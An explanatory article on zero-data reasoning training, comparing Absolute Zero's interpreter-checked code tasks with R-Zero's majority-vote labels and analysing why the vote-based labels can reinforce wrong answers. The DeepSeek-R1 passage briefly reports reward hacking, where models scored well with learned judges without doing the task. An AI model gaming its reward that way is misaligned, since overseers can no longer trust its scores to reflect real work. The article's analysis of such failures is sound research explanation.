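# Zero-Data Reasoning Training: Can a Language Model Improve on Tasks It Sets Itself?

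## What zero-data training is and what it still takes from outside

In zero-data reasoning training, a language model writes its own problems, attempts them, and learns from an automatic reward for correct answers. No person supplies a question or an answer at that stage. The claim is that this practice alone can make the model better at mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Two papers gave the claim its present form in 2025. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model write short programs and used a Python interpreter to check its answers about them. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had one copy of a model write mathematics questions for a second copy to answer, and counted the second copy's most frequent answer as correct. Both papers reported higher scores on benchmarks written by people, without using questions from those benchmarks for training.

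One motive for zero-data training is practical, because reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks requires large sets of expert-written questions. Zhao and colleagues doubt that people can keep producing them at the size and quality that stronger models will need. They also speculate that if AI systems one day surpass human intelligence, those systems may have little left to learn from tasks that people write. How much a system trained this way does without people depends on what "zero" leaves out. Explaining that starts with the ordinary ways of training a model to reason.

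### From imitation to reward

All of these methods begin with a base model, a language model that has been pretrained on a large text corpus but not trained further. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on demonstrations, each containing a question, a worked solution and a final answer, to make it more likely to produce the demonstrated text. Because the model learns by imitation, a person or a stronger model must first write the solutions.

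Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a dataset of only questions and reference answers. The model writes its own reasoning, a program compares the final answer with the reference, and training maximises the average reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes typical checks for mathematics and competitive programming. In mathematics, the model puts its answer in a box where a simple rule can read it. In competitive programming, the submitted code runs against a set of test cases. DeepSeek-AI avoided using a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks because, in large training runs, models had found ways to score well with such judges without doing the task well, a problem known as reward hacking.

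Zero-data training adds an earlier step, in which a proposer writes the tasks that a solver then answers. In Absolute Zero, a single model plays both roles. R-Zero separately trains two copies of the same base model and calls the proposer the Challenger. The solver learns from rewards for correct answers, and the proposer learns from rewards for tasks of suitable difficulty. Difficulty matters so much because of the arithmetic of the training algorithm.

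### How a reward changes the model

R-Zero and DeepSeek's models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does away with that network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and treats their average reward as the expectation. Each answer then receives an advantage, a number for how much better or worse it did than its group:

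advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the solver writes eight answers to a question and two of them are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training then makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. A cap removes any gain from moving the probabilities past a set limit in one update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy. In the basic version, every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so a faulty step in a solution that reaches the correct answer is reinforced as much as the sound steps around it.

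If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. The same happens when all eight are wrong. A solver with a 1% chance of success on a question will get all eight answers wrong about 92% of the time, so nearly all the computation spent on that question is wasted. At a 25% chance of success, all eight answers get the same reward about 10% of the time, and at 50%, less than 1% of the time. The strength of the signal also varies. The sizes of the eight advantages add up to 5.3 when one answer is correct, 6.9 when two are, and 8 when four are.

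A question from a fixed human-written set stops being useful once the solver has mastered it, but a proposer can be trained to keep writing questions of a suitable difficulty. Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for aiming at questions the solver gets right half the time. They cite a result that the distance between the current solver and the best achievable one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the solver's chance of success and β is a constant that controls how strongly training favours varied answers. This lower limit is largest at p = 0.5, which makes the halfway target reasonable but doesn't prove that it is the best one, because the actual distance may be larger than the limit.

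Zhao and colleagues use a related algorithm that averages rewards over all answers of the same task type and role, instead of over answers to a single question. The example above therefore fits R-Zero exactly and Absolute Zero only loosely, though the Absolute Zero proposer also gets no reward for a task the solver always or never solves.

Much of the later argument relies on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single try. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems on a test and never solves the other half, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each try. Both score 50% on pass@1. With 64 tries per problem, the first model still scores 50%, but the second scores very close to 100%. Pass@k at a high k therefore shows how many problems a model can solve at all, even if it seldom gets them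 right. Comparing pass@k before and after training is one way to examine whether the training added ability or drew out ability the model already had.

### Three degrees of "zero"

Researchers have used "zero" in different senses, and the weakest came first. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand, so this training used no worked solutions. The model's pass@1 score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, which is strong evidence that a capable base model can learn to reason at length without demonstrations. But the run still relied on many questions with known answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 32 questions per training step, 10,400 steps and 1.6 passes through the data, which implies roughly 208,000 questions.

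Some methods go further and train a model on questions without supplied answers. They reward the model for signs of confidence, or for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts at the same question. Zhao and colleagues name three such systems from 2025, TTRL, EMPO and Genius, and note that all three still learn from a fixed set of human-written questions. Those questions are a substantial human contribution, because whoever collected them chose the subject and rough difficulty, and probably made sure that most had an answer.

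Absolute Zero and R-Zero remove the questions as well. Other work has since done the same. *LongZero* (2026), which applies the idea to reasoning over long texts, lists extensions to games and AI agents, and a system that starts from a single topic prompt.

| Kind of training | Outside questions | Outside answers | Outside worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | yes | yes | yes |
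| RLVR from a base model (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | yes | yes | no |
| Training without labels (TTRL) | yes | no | no |
| Zero-data training (Absolute Zero, R-Zero) | no | no | no |

### What still comes from outside

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes the zero-data regime as starting from nothing but a base model. This is fair shorthand, but it leaves out several things that people still provide.

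The base model is by far the largest outside input. It was pretrained on an enormous quantity of human writing, and the proposer draws on that material whenever it writes a task. A model's starting point also seems to affect how much it gains. When Zhao and colleagues ran their method on two models of similar size, the average score rose by 10.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which specialises in programming, and by 3.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two models differ in more than their training text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the corpus, but it does suggest that the method builds on what the model learned in pretraining. The group's wording became a little more careful over time. The preprint describes a model that learns "without relying on any external data", whereas the conference abstract of *Absolute Zero* rules out only "external human or distillation data" (distillation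 data is text produced by another model). The same abstract still describes the finished system as trained entirely without external data.

People also write the instructions. The prompt for R-Zero's Challenger describes the model as an expert at setting competition problems and lists the fields of mathematics it may draw on. It calls for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and rules out textbook clichés and famous contest questions. Absolute Zero's designers fixed three types of task in advance, in which the solver has to work out a missing program, input or output. They also supplied one example program, which returns whatever it receives, though they say the base model could have started without it. The 7B model averaged 38.4 on mathematics benchmarks when trained with all three task types and 32.0 with only one, so part of the gain comes from the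 designers' choice of tasks.

Zero-data training also needs a way to check answers. Absolute Zero depends on the Python interpreter, which people built and which gives the right output for a program whether or not the model understands the program. R-Zero needs no interpreter, but it does need answers that a program can compare and count. Huang and colleagues say they chose mathematics partly because its objective answers can be checked by majority vote.

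The last outside contribution is scores on human benchmarks, which never enter the training data but guide how researchers set up these systems. Zhao and colleagues compared versions of their method on standard tests of code and mathematics and found, for instance, that training the solver alone gave an average of 45.4, against 46.8 for training both roles. R-Zero's main results come from step 45 of training. In the same paper, the 4B model's mathematics score falls sharply at step 60, and detecting that decline requires a test with known answers. Benchmarks shape only a handful of design choices, which is very little information compared with a training set of 200,000 questions. Still, a system without access to them would need another way to determine when to stop training.

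"Zero" accurately describes the question-and-answer dataset in one stage of training, but not the whole system.

### Earlier systems and the need for a judge

The idea of a machine that sets its own problems is older than language models. In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) proposed a program that searches for a new task and a change to its problem solver at the same time. It accepts a pair only after showing that the old solver cannot do the new task and that the changed solver can do both the new task and everything learned before. The search favours pairs that are quick to find and check, so early tasks may be as trivial as copying an input to an output, but these stop qualifying once the solver can do them unchanged. A new task can also be to solve an old problem with less time or memory.

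PowerPlay already contains the central idea of the 2025 systems, a search for tasks just beyond what the solver can do. It is stricter than they are because every change to the solver must come with a demonstration that no earlier skill has been lost. Schmidhuber expected that this demonstration would often take up much of the computing time. Absolute Zero and R-Zero have no such test. They adjust the whole model after each batch of answers, with no guarantee that the improvement carries over.

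In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues described in 2018, one agent sets a task by carrying out a series of actions, and a second agent must reverse or repeat them. There is good reason to think the task is possible, because the first agent has just performed it. When a language model writes a question in words, there is no comparable reason to think the question can be answered. Zhao and colleagues cite asymmetric self-play as a precedent for rewarding a proposer according to how well the solver does.

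AlphaZero, the most famous success of learning without human examples, learned Go by playing against versions of itself and reached superhuman strength. Go suits this kind of training unusually well. Once a game is over, the rules determine the winner, and a short program can apply them without error and with very little computation. Every legal position is a proper problem, so nobody has to check that it makes sense. The opponent also improves along with the learner, which keeps the games from becoming too easy.

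Natural language has no equivalent of AlphaZero's game rules. No procedure can take an argument about whether a treaty was fair and return the correct verdict. Even a school mathematics problem written in words may leave out a condition, so that it has two equally defensible answers or none. A model that writes its own questions therefore faces two difficulties that AlphaZero did not. It may pose a bad question, or it may accept a wrong answer to a good one.

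Formal mathematics is closer to Go. In 2024 Poesia and colleagues presented Minimo, which trains one part that proposes conjectures and another that tries to prove them. When statements and proofs are written in a formal language, a computer can check each step against fixed rules, so a false proof has little chance of earning a reward. But everything has to be written in that language, and most of what people ask of a language model is not.

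In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank kinds of checking from formal verifiers, the strongest, to a model's assessment of its own work, the weakest. They observe that self-improvement has been most convincing where the checking is strong, and that training on self-generated material tends to go wrong where answers cannot be checked. They drew this pattern from a very young literature, most of it posted in 2026, and did not test it by experiment. It does fit the history, including the two founding systems, which check answers differently. Absolute Zero uses an outside check, which it gets by limiting its tasks to programs. R-Zero can pose questions in ordinary language, but it takes the solver's own majority answer as correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that creative writing and dialogue remain difficult for R-Zero because such tasks have no clear standard of correctness.

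## Code tasks the model writes and a Python interpreter checks

Zhao and colleagues use the name Absolute Zero for the general idea of learning from self-written tasks, and call their system the Absolute Zero Reasoner. The system uses the Python interpreter twice, first to compute the correct answer to a proposed task and later to check the solver's answer.

### Three questions about one program

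The basic unit is a triplet (p, i, o) of a program, an input and the output the program returns for that input. The proposer writes only the program and the input. The interpreter runs the program on the input to get the output, so o = p(i) by construction. Deduction tasks hide the output from the solver, abduction tasks hide the input, and induction tasks hide the program.

The short program below, invented for illustration, goes through a list of whole numbers, adds each even number to a total and subtracts 1 from the total for each odd number.

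```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total = total + n
        else:
            total = total - 1
    return total
```

With the input [4, 3, 6], the total goes from 4 to 3 to 9, so the output is 9. The same program can serve all three types of task.

| Task type | What the solver sees | What the solver must write | How the interpreter checks it |
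|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | the program and [4, 3, 6] | the output | compares the answer with the stored output, 9 |
| Abduction | the program and 9 | an input that gives 9 | runs the program on the solver's input |
| Induction | some inputs with their outputs, and a short message | a program | runs the solver's program on inputs it has not seen |

The solver cannot run code, so for a deduction task it has to trace the program in words, keeping track of each variable until the program ends. The interpreter compares the solver's predicted output with the program's actual output as Python values, so an extra space in a list makes no difference.

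Abduction needs a different check because several inputs can give the same output. Both [1, 10] and [10, 1] give 9, so comparing the solver's answer with the original input could reject a correct answer. The interpreter instead runs the program on the solver's proposed input and accepts that input if the output is 9. This check takes a single run, but finding a suitable input can take a long search. Zhao and colleagues saw the solver try an input, trace the program, and try another when the result did not match. During training, its answers lengthened more on abduction tasks than on the other two types.

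For induction, the proposer receives a program from an earlier task and writes a set of new inputs for it (ten in the paper's printed example), along with a message to the solver. The interpreter computes the outputs. The solver then sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, while the system keeps the other half for the test.

Suppose the solver sees five pairs from the illustration: [2] gives 2, [5] gives −1, [2, 4] gives 6, [4, 3, 6] gives 9, and the empty list gives 0. It might conclude that the program adds the even numbers and subtracts 1 if the list contains any odd number. That rule fits all five pairs but fails on the hidden input [3, 5], where it gives −1 and the true output is −2. A program that only stores the five visible outputs also fails on the hidden pairs.

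Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so the pairs alone may not be enough for the solver to work out which one to write. The message helps narrow the choice. It can be a hint or a complete coding question, but the proposer is instructed not to include the code. The solver's program can differ from the original because only its outputs are checked. Zhao and colleagues found that the solver's versions were on average slightly simpler than the proposer's, by 0.27 on a standard measure of how hard code is to follow.

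### What the validity checks let through

A proposed program has to pass three checks, which together form the system's data gate, before it can become a training task.

First, the interpreter runs the program on the proposed input. The system discards the proposal if the run causes an error or returns nothing.

The second check looks for packages on a forbidden list, which covers tools for starting other processes, reading system settings, generating random numbers, telling the time and computing cryptographic hashes. Zhao and colleagues say the check is meant to prevent damage to the computer that runs the code. A list of names is fairly weak protection, and they recommend that others use a separate code-running service for greater safety. The ban on hashes also keeps out abduction tasks that would be practically impossible to solve, because cryptographic hash functions are designed to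 be very hard to reverse.

The last check is for determinism, which means that a program always returns the same output for the same input. Otherwise, the program's output could differ from the stored answer on a later run, and a correct solver could lose its reward. The formal definition covers every input and any number of runs, but the system runs the program only twice, on the proposed input, and compares the results. A program that returned an unusual value once in every hundred runs would pass about 98% of the time. The ban on random-number and clock packages removes the most obvious nondeterministic programs.

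An induction task is valid only if all its inputs pass, but Zhao and colleagues do not constrain the message, so a misleading message can enter training alongside correct examples.

These checks guarantee that a task has a correct answer, but not that it requires the reasoning it appears to require. One abduction task printed in the paper has a long program whose comments describe rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list. The program uses only the list's length, so any list of 20 items, even 20 zeros, produces the printed output. The solver still has to work out that the length should be 20, which takes some care, but the task is much simpler than the proposer's description suggests.

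Some programs also contain hints, or even the answer. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the proposer's comments sometimes explained what a function did. When they removed the comments to make the tasks harder, performance dropped significantly. They suggest that comments let the proposer pass hints to the solver, which makes some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. They also tried removing global variables, which are values defined outside the main function, because these sometimes revealed the answer to an abduction task. This lowered performance on the self-written tasks too.

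The second result has at least two possible explanations. The solver may learn something by reasoning towards an answer that is already visible, or the clean-up may have interfered with the proposer's training by rewarding it for a task that differed from the one it had written. Zhao and colleagues mention both explanations but give no figures to distinguish them. In the final system they left comments and global variables in place, except in the programs that start the process.

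### How old tasks produce new ones

The system stores valid tasks in three buffers, one for each task type, and first fills them before training begins. The base model starts from the designers' one example, the identity function, and writes new programs and inputs. The valid ones become examples for further proposals. This continues until the seed set is four times the batch size, or 256 triplets for a batch of 64. The deduction and abduction buffers start with this set. For the induction buffer, the model writes inputs and messages for programs from the same set.

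Once training begins, each prompt for a deduction or abduction task shows the proposer six past triplets chosen at random. It includes instructions to write something different from all six, with a program that requires many steps of reasoning and finishes within 10 seconds. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the changing examples with a fixed prompt, the average mathematics score of their 7B base model fell from 38.4 to 33.1 and its coding score fell from 55.2 to 54.4. Showing past tasks probably helps by leading the proposer to write new programs, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

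Every valid deduction or abduction task goes into the buffer for its type, even if the proposer received no reward for it. A program that is trivial for the solver can thus return later as an example. The buffers also keep the solver's batches full when the proposer produces too few valid tasks. If a batch has only 50 new deduction tasks instead of 64, the system adds 14 old ones chosen at random from the deduction buffer.

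How the system chooses old examples appears to matter. Zhao and colleagues tried favouring recent programs and observed what they call "potential collapse", but they do not describe what happened or give any measurements. A plausible explanation is that each new set of tasks would resemble the last, so any loss of variety would compound. Sampling evenly from the whole buffer keeps early programs in use as examples. However, Zhao and colleagues chose even sampling for its simplicity, so their brief trial is weak evidence that favouring recent programs is harmful.

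They also tried taking the seed set from LeetCode, a large collection of human-written programming exercises, instead of letting the model write it. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point as in the standard system, while mathematics scores ended up lower. This suggests that the very simple starting point did not hold the model back on code. The mathematics result is harder to interpret because the paper reports no scores for this trial.

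### What the model learns from each answer

Both roles contribute to a single objective. Written with E for an average, training looks for the model parameters θ that maximise

E over examples z and proposed tasks τ [ r_propose(τ) + λ · E over answers y [ r_solve(y, y*) ] ]

Here z is the material given to the proposer, such as past triplets. The proposer writes a task τ, the interpreter turns it into a question with a correct answer y*, and the solver writes an answer y. The number λ sets the weight of solving relative to proposing. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. Both roles share one set of parameters, so each update for one role can also change how the model performs the other.

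The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The format puts the reasoning and the final answer in separate marked parts so that a program can find the answer. The smaller penalty for a well-formatted mistake gives the model a reason to follow the format even when it cannot solve the task. Format penalties also apply to the proposer.

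Formatting can dominate training in a small model. Lucy Wingard and two teammates spent about five days on a reproduction as their final project for ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering. They used a 3B model and replaced general Python programs with one narrow family of problems about prime numbers. Over 200 rounds of training, accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points. The proposer's reward stayed low until about step 180 because the model had not learned to format its proposals. Whenever a proposal was badly formatted, the solver received a problem the team had prepared, so most of the improvement probably came from those problems. When the proposer learned the format, held-out accuracy dropped, and the run was too short to find out whether it would recover. The model was too small and the problems too narrow for this to be more than weak evidence about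 whether the original method works, but the run shows that rising accuracy in such a system need not come from the tasks the model sets itself.

Even in the full system, the reward depends only on the answer, not the reasoning. In one of the paper's induction examples, the solver had to write a program that sorts a list, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. It made arithmetic mistakes, decided that some of the outputs it had received might be wrong, and changed two of them from 17 and 5 to 13 and 0. The original values were right, and the solver's final program, which is correct, returns them. Zhao and colleagues present this as a case of the model checking its program against each example, but its checks contradict the program. An answer like this would pass the interpreter's test, so training would reinforce the faulty checking too.

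Short outputs make a lucky answer more likely. In a deduction task printed for the Llama model, the program tests whether a word begins with "code", and the input is "cookie". The model at first reasoned wrongly that the test would succeed, but then gave the correct output, False. A guess between True and False is right half the time. Induction tasks are harder to pass by luck because the program has to work on several hidden inputs.

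Once a reward is available, the solver's training is much like ordinary RLVR. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), who used the released code to train two models of their own, describe it in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* as RLVR in which the proposer determines the mix of tasks. The training differs from the group-based method used in R-Zero in its baseline, the average against which the system judges each reward.

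GRPO compares several answers to the same question. Absolute Zero's published settings use only one training answer per task, plus eight attempts to estimate the task's difficulty for the proposer's reward, so it needs another basis for comparison. Its algorithm, Task-Relative REINFORCE++, keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for each combination of task type and role. With three task types and two roles, that makes six baselines:

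advantage = (reward − mean reward for this task type and role) ÷ standard deviation for this task type and role

A made-up example shows why each task type has its own baseline. Suppose the solver gets 80% of deduction tasks and 20% of induction tasks right, and every wrong answer has the correct format. If the two types shared a baseline and had equal numbers of tasks, every correct answer would have an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1. Training would then mostly encourage the solver's deduction answers and discourage its induction answers, largely because deduction is easier. With separate baselines, a correct deduction answer gets +0.5 and a wrong one −2, while a correct induction answer gets +2 and a wrong one −0.5. A correct induction answer now counts four times as much as a correct deduction answer, and the advantages within each type average zero.

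An easy deduction task and a hard one share the same baseline, so the baseline does not correct for differences in difficulty within a task type. In this example, a correct answer to a question the solver always gets right still receives +0.5, whereas GRPO would give it zero. The proposer's reward discourages such questions but does not keep them out of the solver's batch.

A full batch contains 384 items, 64 for each of the six combinations, and the published settings specify 500 training steps. Zhao and colleagues cap each update, as GRPO does, but leave out the penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the objective does not keep the model close to its starting point.

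### How much each task type contributes

Zhao and colleagues tested whether all three task types are needed by removing some of them and training their 7B base model again. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages. The untrained model scored 39.8.

| Task types in training | Coding average | Mathematics average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
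| Deduction and abduction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction, abduction and induction | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Deduction alone brings half of the total gain of 7 points, even though it only trains the model to predict what programs return, while the benchmarks test writing new code and solving mathematics problems. Adding abduction raises the overall score by only 0.5 points. Adding induction as well raises it by another 3.0, mostly from higher mathematics scores.

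Zhao and colleagues conclude that each type makes a distinct and essential contribution. The evidence for induction is reasonably good, but the evidence for abduction is thin. Two of the six mathematics tests are AIME papers with 30 questions each, and one extra correct answer on either raises the overall score by almost 0.3. A gain of 0.5 therefore equals about two AIME questions. No run used induction alone or with only one of the other types, so induction might produce most of the benefit by itself, or it might help only a model that also practises tracing programs. The comparison covers one model, and the relative value of the types could differ for a larger model or one that already specialises in code.

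Unlike the other two task types, induction requires the solver to find a general rule from examples and a description in words. This is closer to writing code for a user and to solving a mathematics problem than following a given program is, which may explain induction's effect. The explanation fits the scores, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it directly.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a fourth task type, in which the proposer wrote a program that would fail and the solver predicted what kind of error Python would report. The normal validity check rejects such programs, so this task needed a separate rule that counted an error as the correct answer. They saw no noticeable change in later performance and dropped the task because it required extra computation. One possible reason for the lack of change is that predicting an error involves much the same tracing as deduction. They give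 no scores for this trial and call for a more thorough investigation, so the trial shows only that adding another task type does not automatically help.

### Reasoning that these tasks leave out

Programs can express more kinds of problems than they might seem to. Zhao and colleagues show this with two puzzles they wrote by hand as abduction tasks for their 14B model. In the first, a program blanks out 51 cells of a completed Sudoku board, and the model has to find the completed board from the remaining numbers. In the second, a program returns True only for one pair of numbers that satisfies a complicated set of clues about their sum and product.

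The model solved both puzzles correctly, but neither shows much about the training. The Sudoku program picks its blanks at random, so it would fail the determinism check, and its package for random numbers is on the forbidden list. The usual abduction check would also almost always reject a correct solution, because running the program on the correct board would blank out different cells. For the number puzzle, the model described the clues and then stated the answer, 4 and 13, without deriving it. The puzzle is well known, so the model may have remembered the answer from pretraining.

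Random behaviour is the clearest omission, and Zhao and colleagues say future versions should include it. A deterministic program can still calculate a probability, but the solver cannot practise predicting a process whose result varies from run to run. The instructions also exclude files, network requests and any other outside state. The solver writes one answer to a fixed question and never has to act, see what happens and adjust its plan.

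A larger gap is that test runs cannot prove a claim about infinitely many inputs. In the illustration, adding the even numbers and then subtracting the count of odd numbers gives the same result as the original program for every possible list, which a short argument can prove. Absolute Zero's interpreter can confirm only that two programs agree on the inputs it tries, so a solver's program that mishandled negative numbers would pass an induction test if no hidden list contained a negative number.

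*Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a later system that rewards reasoning of this kind through a game between two players, Alice and Bob, in Haskell. In half of the rounds, Alice receives a program and must write a different one that returns the same output for all inputs, along with a formal proof that a computer can check. In the other half, she writes a program whose output differs on at least one input and supplies that input as evidence. Alice aims for programs that Bob will misjudge. Self-play can therefore use a stronger check than single runs, but this game starts from a dataset of existing Haskell programs, so it is not zero-data training as defined here. Writing valid proofs is also far harder than writing a program and one input for it.

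Absolute Zero's tasks are also limited to text. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) extends checking by execution to questions about video. Each video comes from a program that specifies the objects and rules of a small artificial world, so the record of the program's run shows what happened and when. One role writes questions about those events and another answers them. The system uses the record to check that each question is valid and to compute the reward for each answer, without a majority vote or a second model as judge. This gives reliable checks only for videos that a program has generated. Freely worded questions can also be ambiguous or give away their own answers, problems that code avoids, so they need a further filter.

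Absolute Zero's solver gets little practice in turning an unclear situation into a precise problem. For example, to work out whether a delivery van can finish its round before noon, a person must first decide which facts matter, what to assume about traffic and what counts as finishing. In deduction and abduction tasks, the program already specifies everything of this kind. Induction comes closer, because the solver works partly from a description in words, but the hidden examples still determine what its program must do.

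## Written questions whose answers are settled by majority vote

R-Zero grades mathematics questions written in words by majority vote among the Solver's own answers, because these questions contain no program for a Python interpreter to run. It can therefore use any question whose answer is short enough for a program to compare, but no outside check corrects the Solver's mistakes.

### One iteration of R-Zero

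Huang and colleagues train the Challenger and the Solver in turn, freezing each while the other learns, and call one full cycle an iteration.

The cycle begins when the Challenger writes a batch of questions. The frozen Solver answers each question ten times, and a program finds the most frequent answer and calculates the agreement, the share of the ten answers that match it. GRPO then updates the Challenger, using a reward that is highest when agreement is one half and lower for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

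Next, the updated Challenger writes 8,000 candidate questions for the Solver to practise on. The Solver again gives ten answers to each, and the most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. R-Zero keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.

Finally, the Solver trains on the remaining questions. It writes new answers to each one, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the stored label and 0 otherwise. The labels stay fixed during this stage, so the Solver learns to give the answer it gave most often before. The next iteration starts from the two updated models.

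Suppose the Challenger asks how many ways four people can sit at a round table, if rotating everyone by one seat counts as the same arrangement. The right answer is 6. A common mistake is to answer 24, the number of ways to seat four people in a row. If five of the Solver's ten answers are 24, four are 6 and one is 12, the pseudo-label is 24. Agreement is one half, so the question enters training. If the Solver's new answers split the same way, GRPO gives every 24 an advantage of +1 and every other answer −1, which makes the correct answer less likely after training.

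The upper limit of seven matching answers removes questions that are too easy for the model to learn much from. The lower limit of three removes very hard questions, and Huang and colleagues argue that it also improves quality, because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or its label is unreliable. Some ambiguous questions will still get through. If the Challenger had not mentioned rotations, 6 and 24 would both be defensible answers, and the same split of votes would pass the filter.

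### When a vote finds the right answer

Voting over a model's own answers, known as self-consistency, was already a common way to raise accuracy before R-Zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites PaLM-540B, an older Google model, which got 56.5% on a school mathematics benchmark with one answer per problem and 74.4% with a vote over 40 answers.

The mathematics behind majority voting dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that choose between two verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that jurors vote independently and that each has the same chance of being right, which must be above one half. Under those conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the jury grows.

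When a solver chooses between two answers, taking a majority vote over independent samples makes it more accurate if it is usually right and less accurate if it is usually wrong. A solver that is right 60% of the time produces a correct majority about 73% of the time with 9 samples and about 98% of the time with 99. For a solver that is right only 40% of the time, those figures are about 27% and 2%.

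Most mathematics questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win with less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that a model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers are scattered. With enough samples, the correct answer only has to be more common than the most popular wrong one. At 30%, it will beat seven different mistakes at 10% each but lose to a single mistake at 40%.

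On hard questions, the majority answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares single answers with votes over 64 answers on a benchmark of difficult science problems. For small models, voting lowered expected accuracy on most of the problems, and the rate was similar on 151 problems set aside in advance and across two model families. Two tests meant to identify, from only a few samples, which problems to vote on did not prevent the losses.

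Majority voting can make a correct answer less likely on most questions and still raise average accuracy, because a drop from 10% to almost zero is much smaller than a rise from 60% to almost 100%. That helps if the goal is a better test score. R-Zero, however, trains on every label that passes its filter, whether or not it is correct. Its Challenger also learns to write questions near the limit of the Solver's ability, where a common mistake is more likely to win the vote.

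### Why samples from one model repeat the same mistakes

Ten answers from one model are not necessarily independent votes, even if the model writes each without seeing the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same error if they heard the same misleading witness. A model's answers have even more in common, because the model produces them all from the same learned parameters and the same wording of the question.

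For any one question, the samples are independent draws, and the voting arithmetic holds if it uses the solver's chance of success on that question. Dependence appears across a set of questions because a wrong first answer makes it more likely that the question is one this solver tends to get wrong. The second answer is then more likely to be wrong too. An average accuracy of 60% is therefore a poor guide to whether a majority vote will be right.

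The following made-up cases show how much can differ even when average accuracy is the same. In each, the solver chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time overall.

| How the solver's accuracy varies | 1 sample | Vote over 3 | Vote over 9 | Vote over very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 65% | 73% | nearly 100% |
| 85% on half the questions, 35% on the other half | 60% | 61% | 58% | 50% |
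| Always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the middle case, a small vote raises accuracy slightly and a larger one lowers it, because the easy questions gain most of what they can from the first few votes while the hard ones keep getting worse as votes are added. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier researchers who found that accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of samples and attributed this to the same mixture of easy and hard questions.

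Careful reasoning may make the samples more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of fixed models on and off and compared 74,944 samples over five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, so agreement was weaker evidence of a correct answer. The overall harm was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which choosing between differing answers could affect the result.

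Althoubi tried giving more weight to confident answers, but after statistical correction, none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model beat a plain majority vote. High values of one common measure of confidence, the probability a model assigns to its answer, predicted correct answers with reasoning off but wrong answers with reasoning on. Althoubi tested finished models rather than R-Zero, but a Solver that learns to reason from its own votes could plausibly have the same problem.

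### The most useful questions have the least reliable labels

R-Zero's training questions have two conflicting requirements. The Solver's answers to a question must differ, because GRPO provides no training signal when all the rewards in a group are identical. The question also needs a correct label, and the best sign of a correct label is that the answers agree.

Suppose every question has two possible answers and the Solver has a 70% chance of being right on each attempt. It answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If all ten answers agree, the label is almost certainly correct. With a 7–3 split it is correct about 97% of the time, with a 6–4 split about 84%, and with a 5–5 split only half the time. Yet the Challenger earns its highest reward for questions that split the Solver evenly, and questions with unanimous answers are left out of the Solver's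 training set.

RLVR and Absolute Zero avoid the conflict because their labels come from outside the solver. In R-Zero, the label and the estimate of difficulty come from the same ten answers. Huang and colleagues call the share of matching answers the Solver's "empirical accuracy", but it measures agreement. A share of one half may mean that the question is suitably hard, that it has two readings, or that half of the samples share a mistake. Choosing questions with a share near one half does give a strong training signal, as the theory predicts, but that signal can reinforce a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

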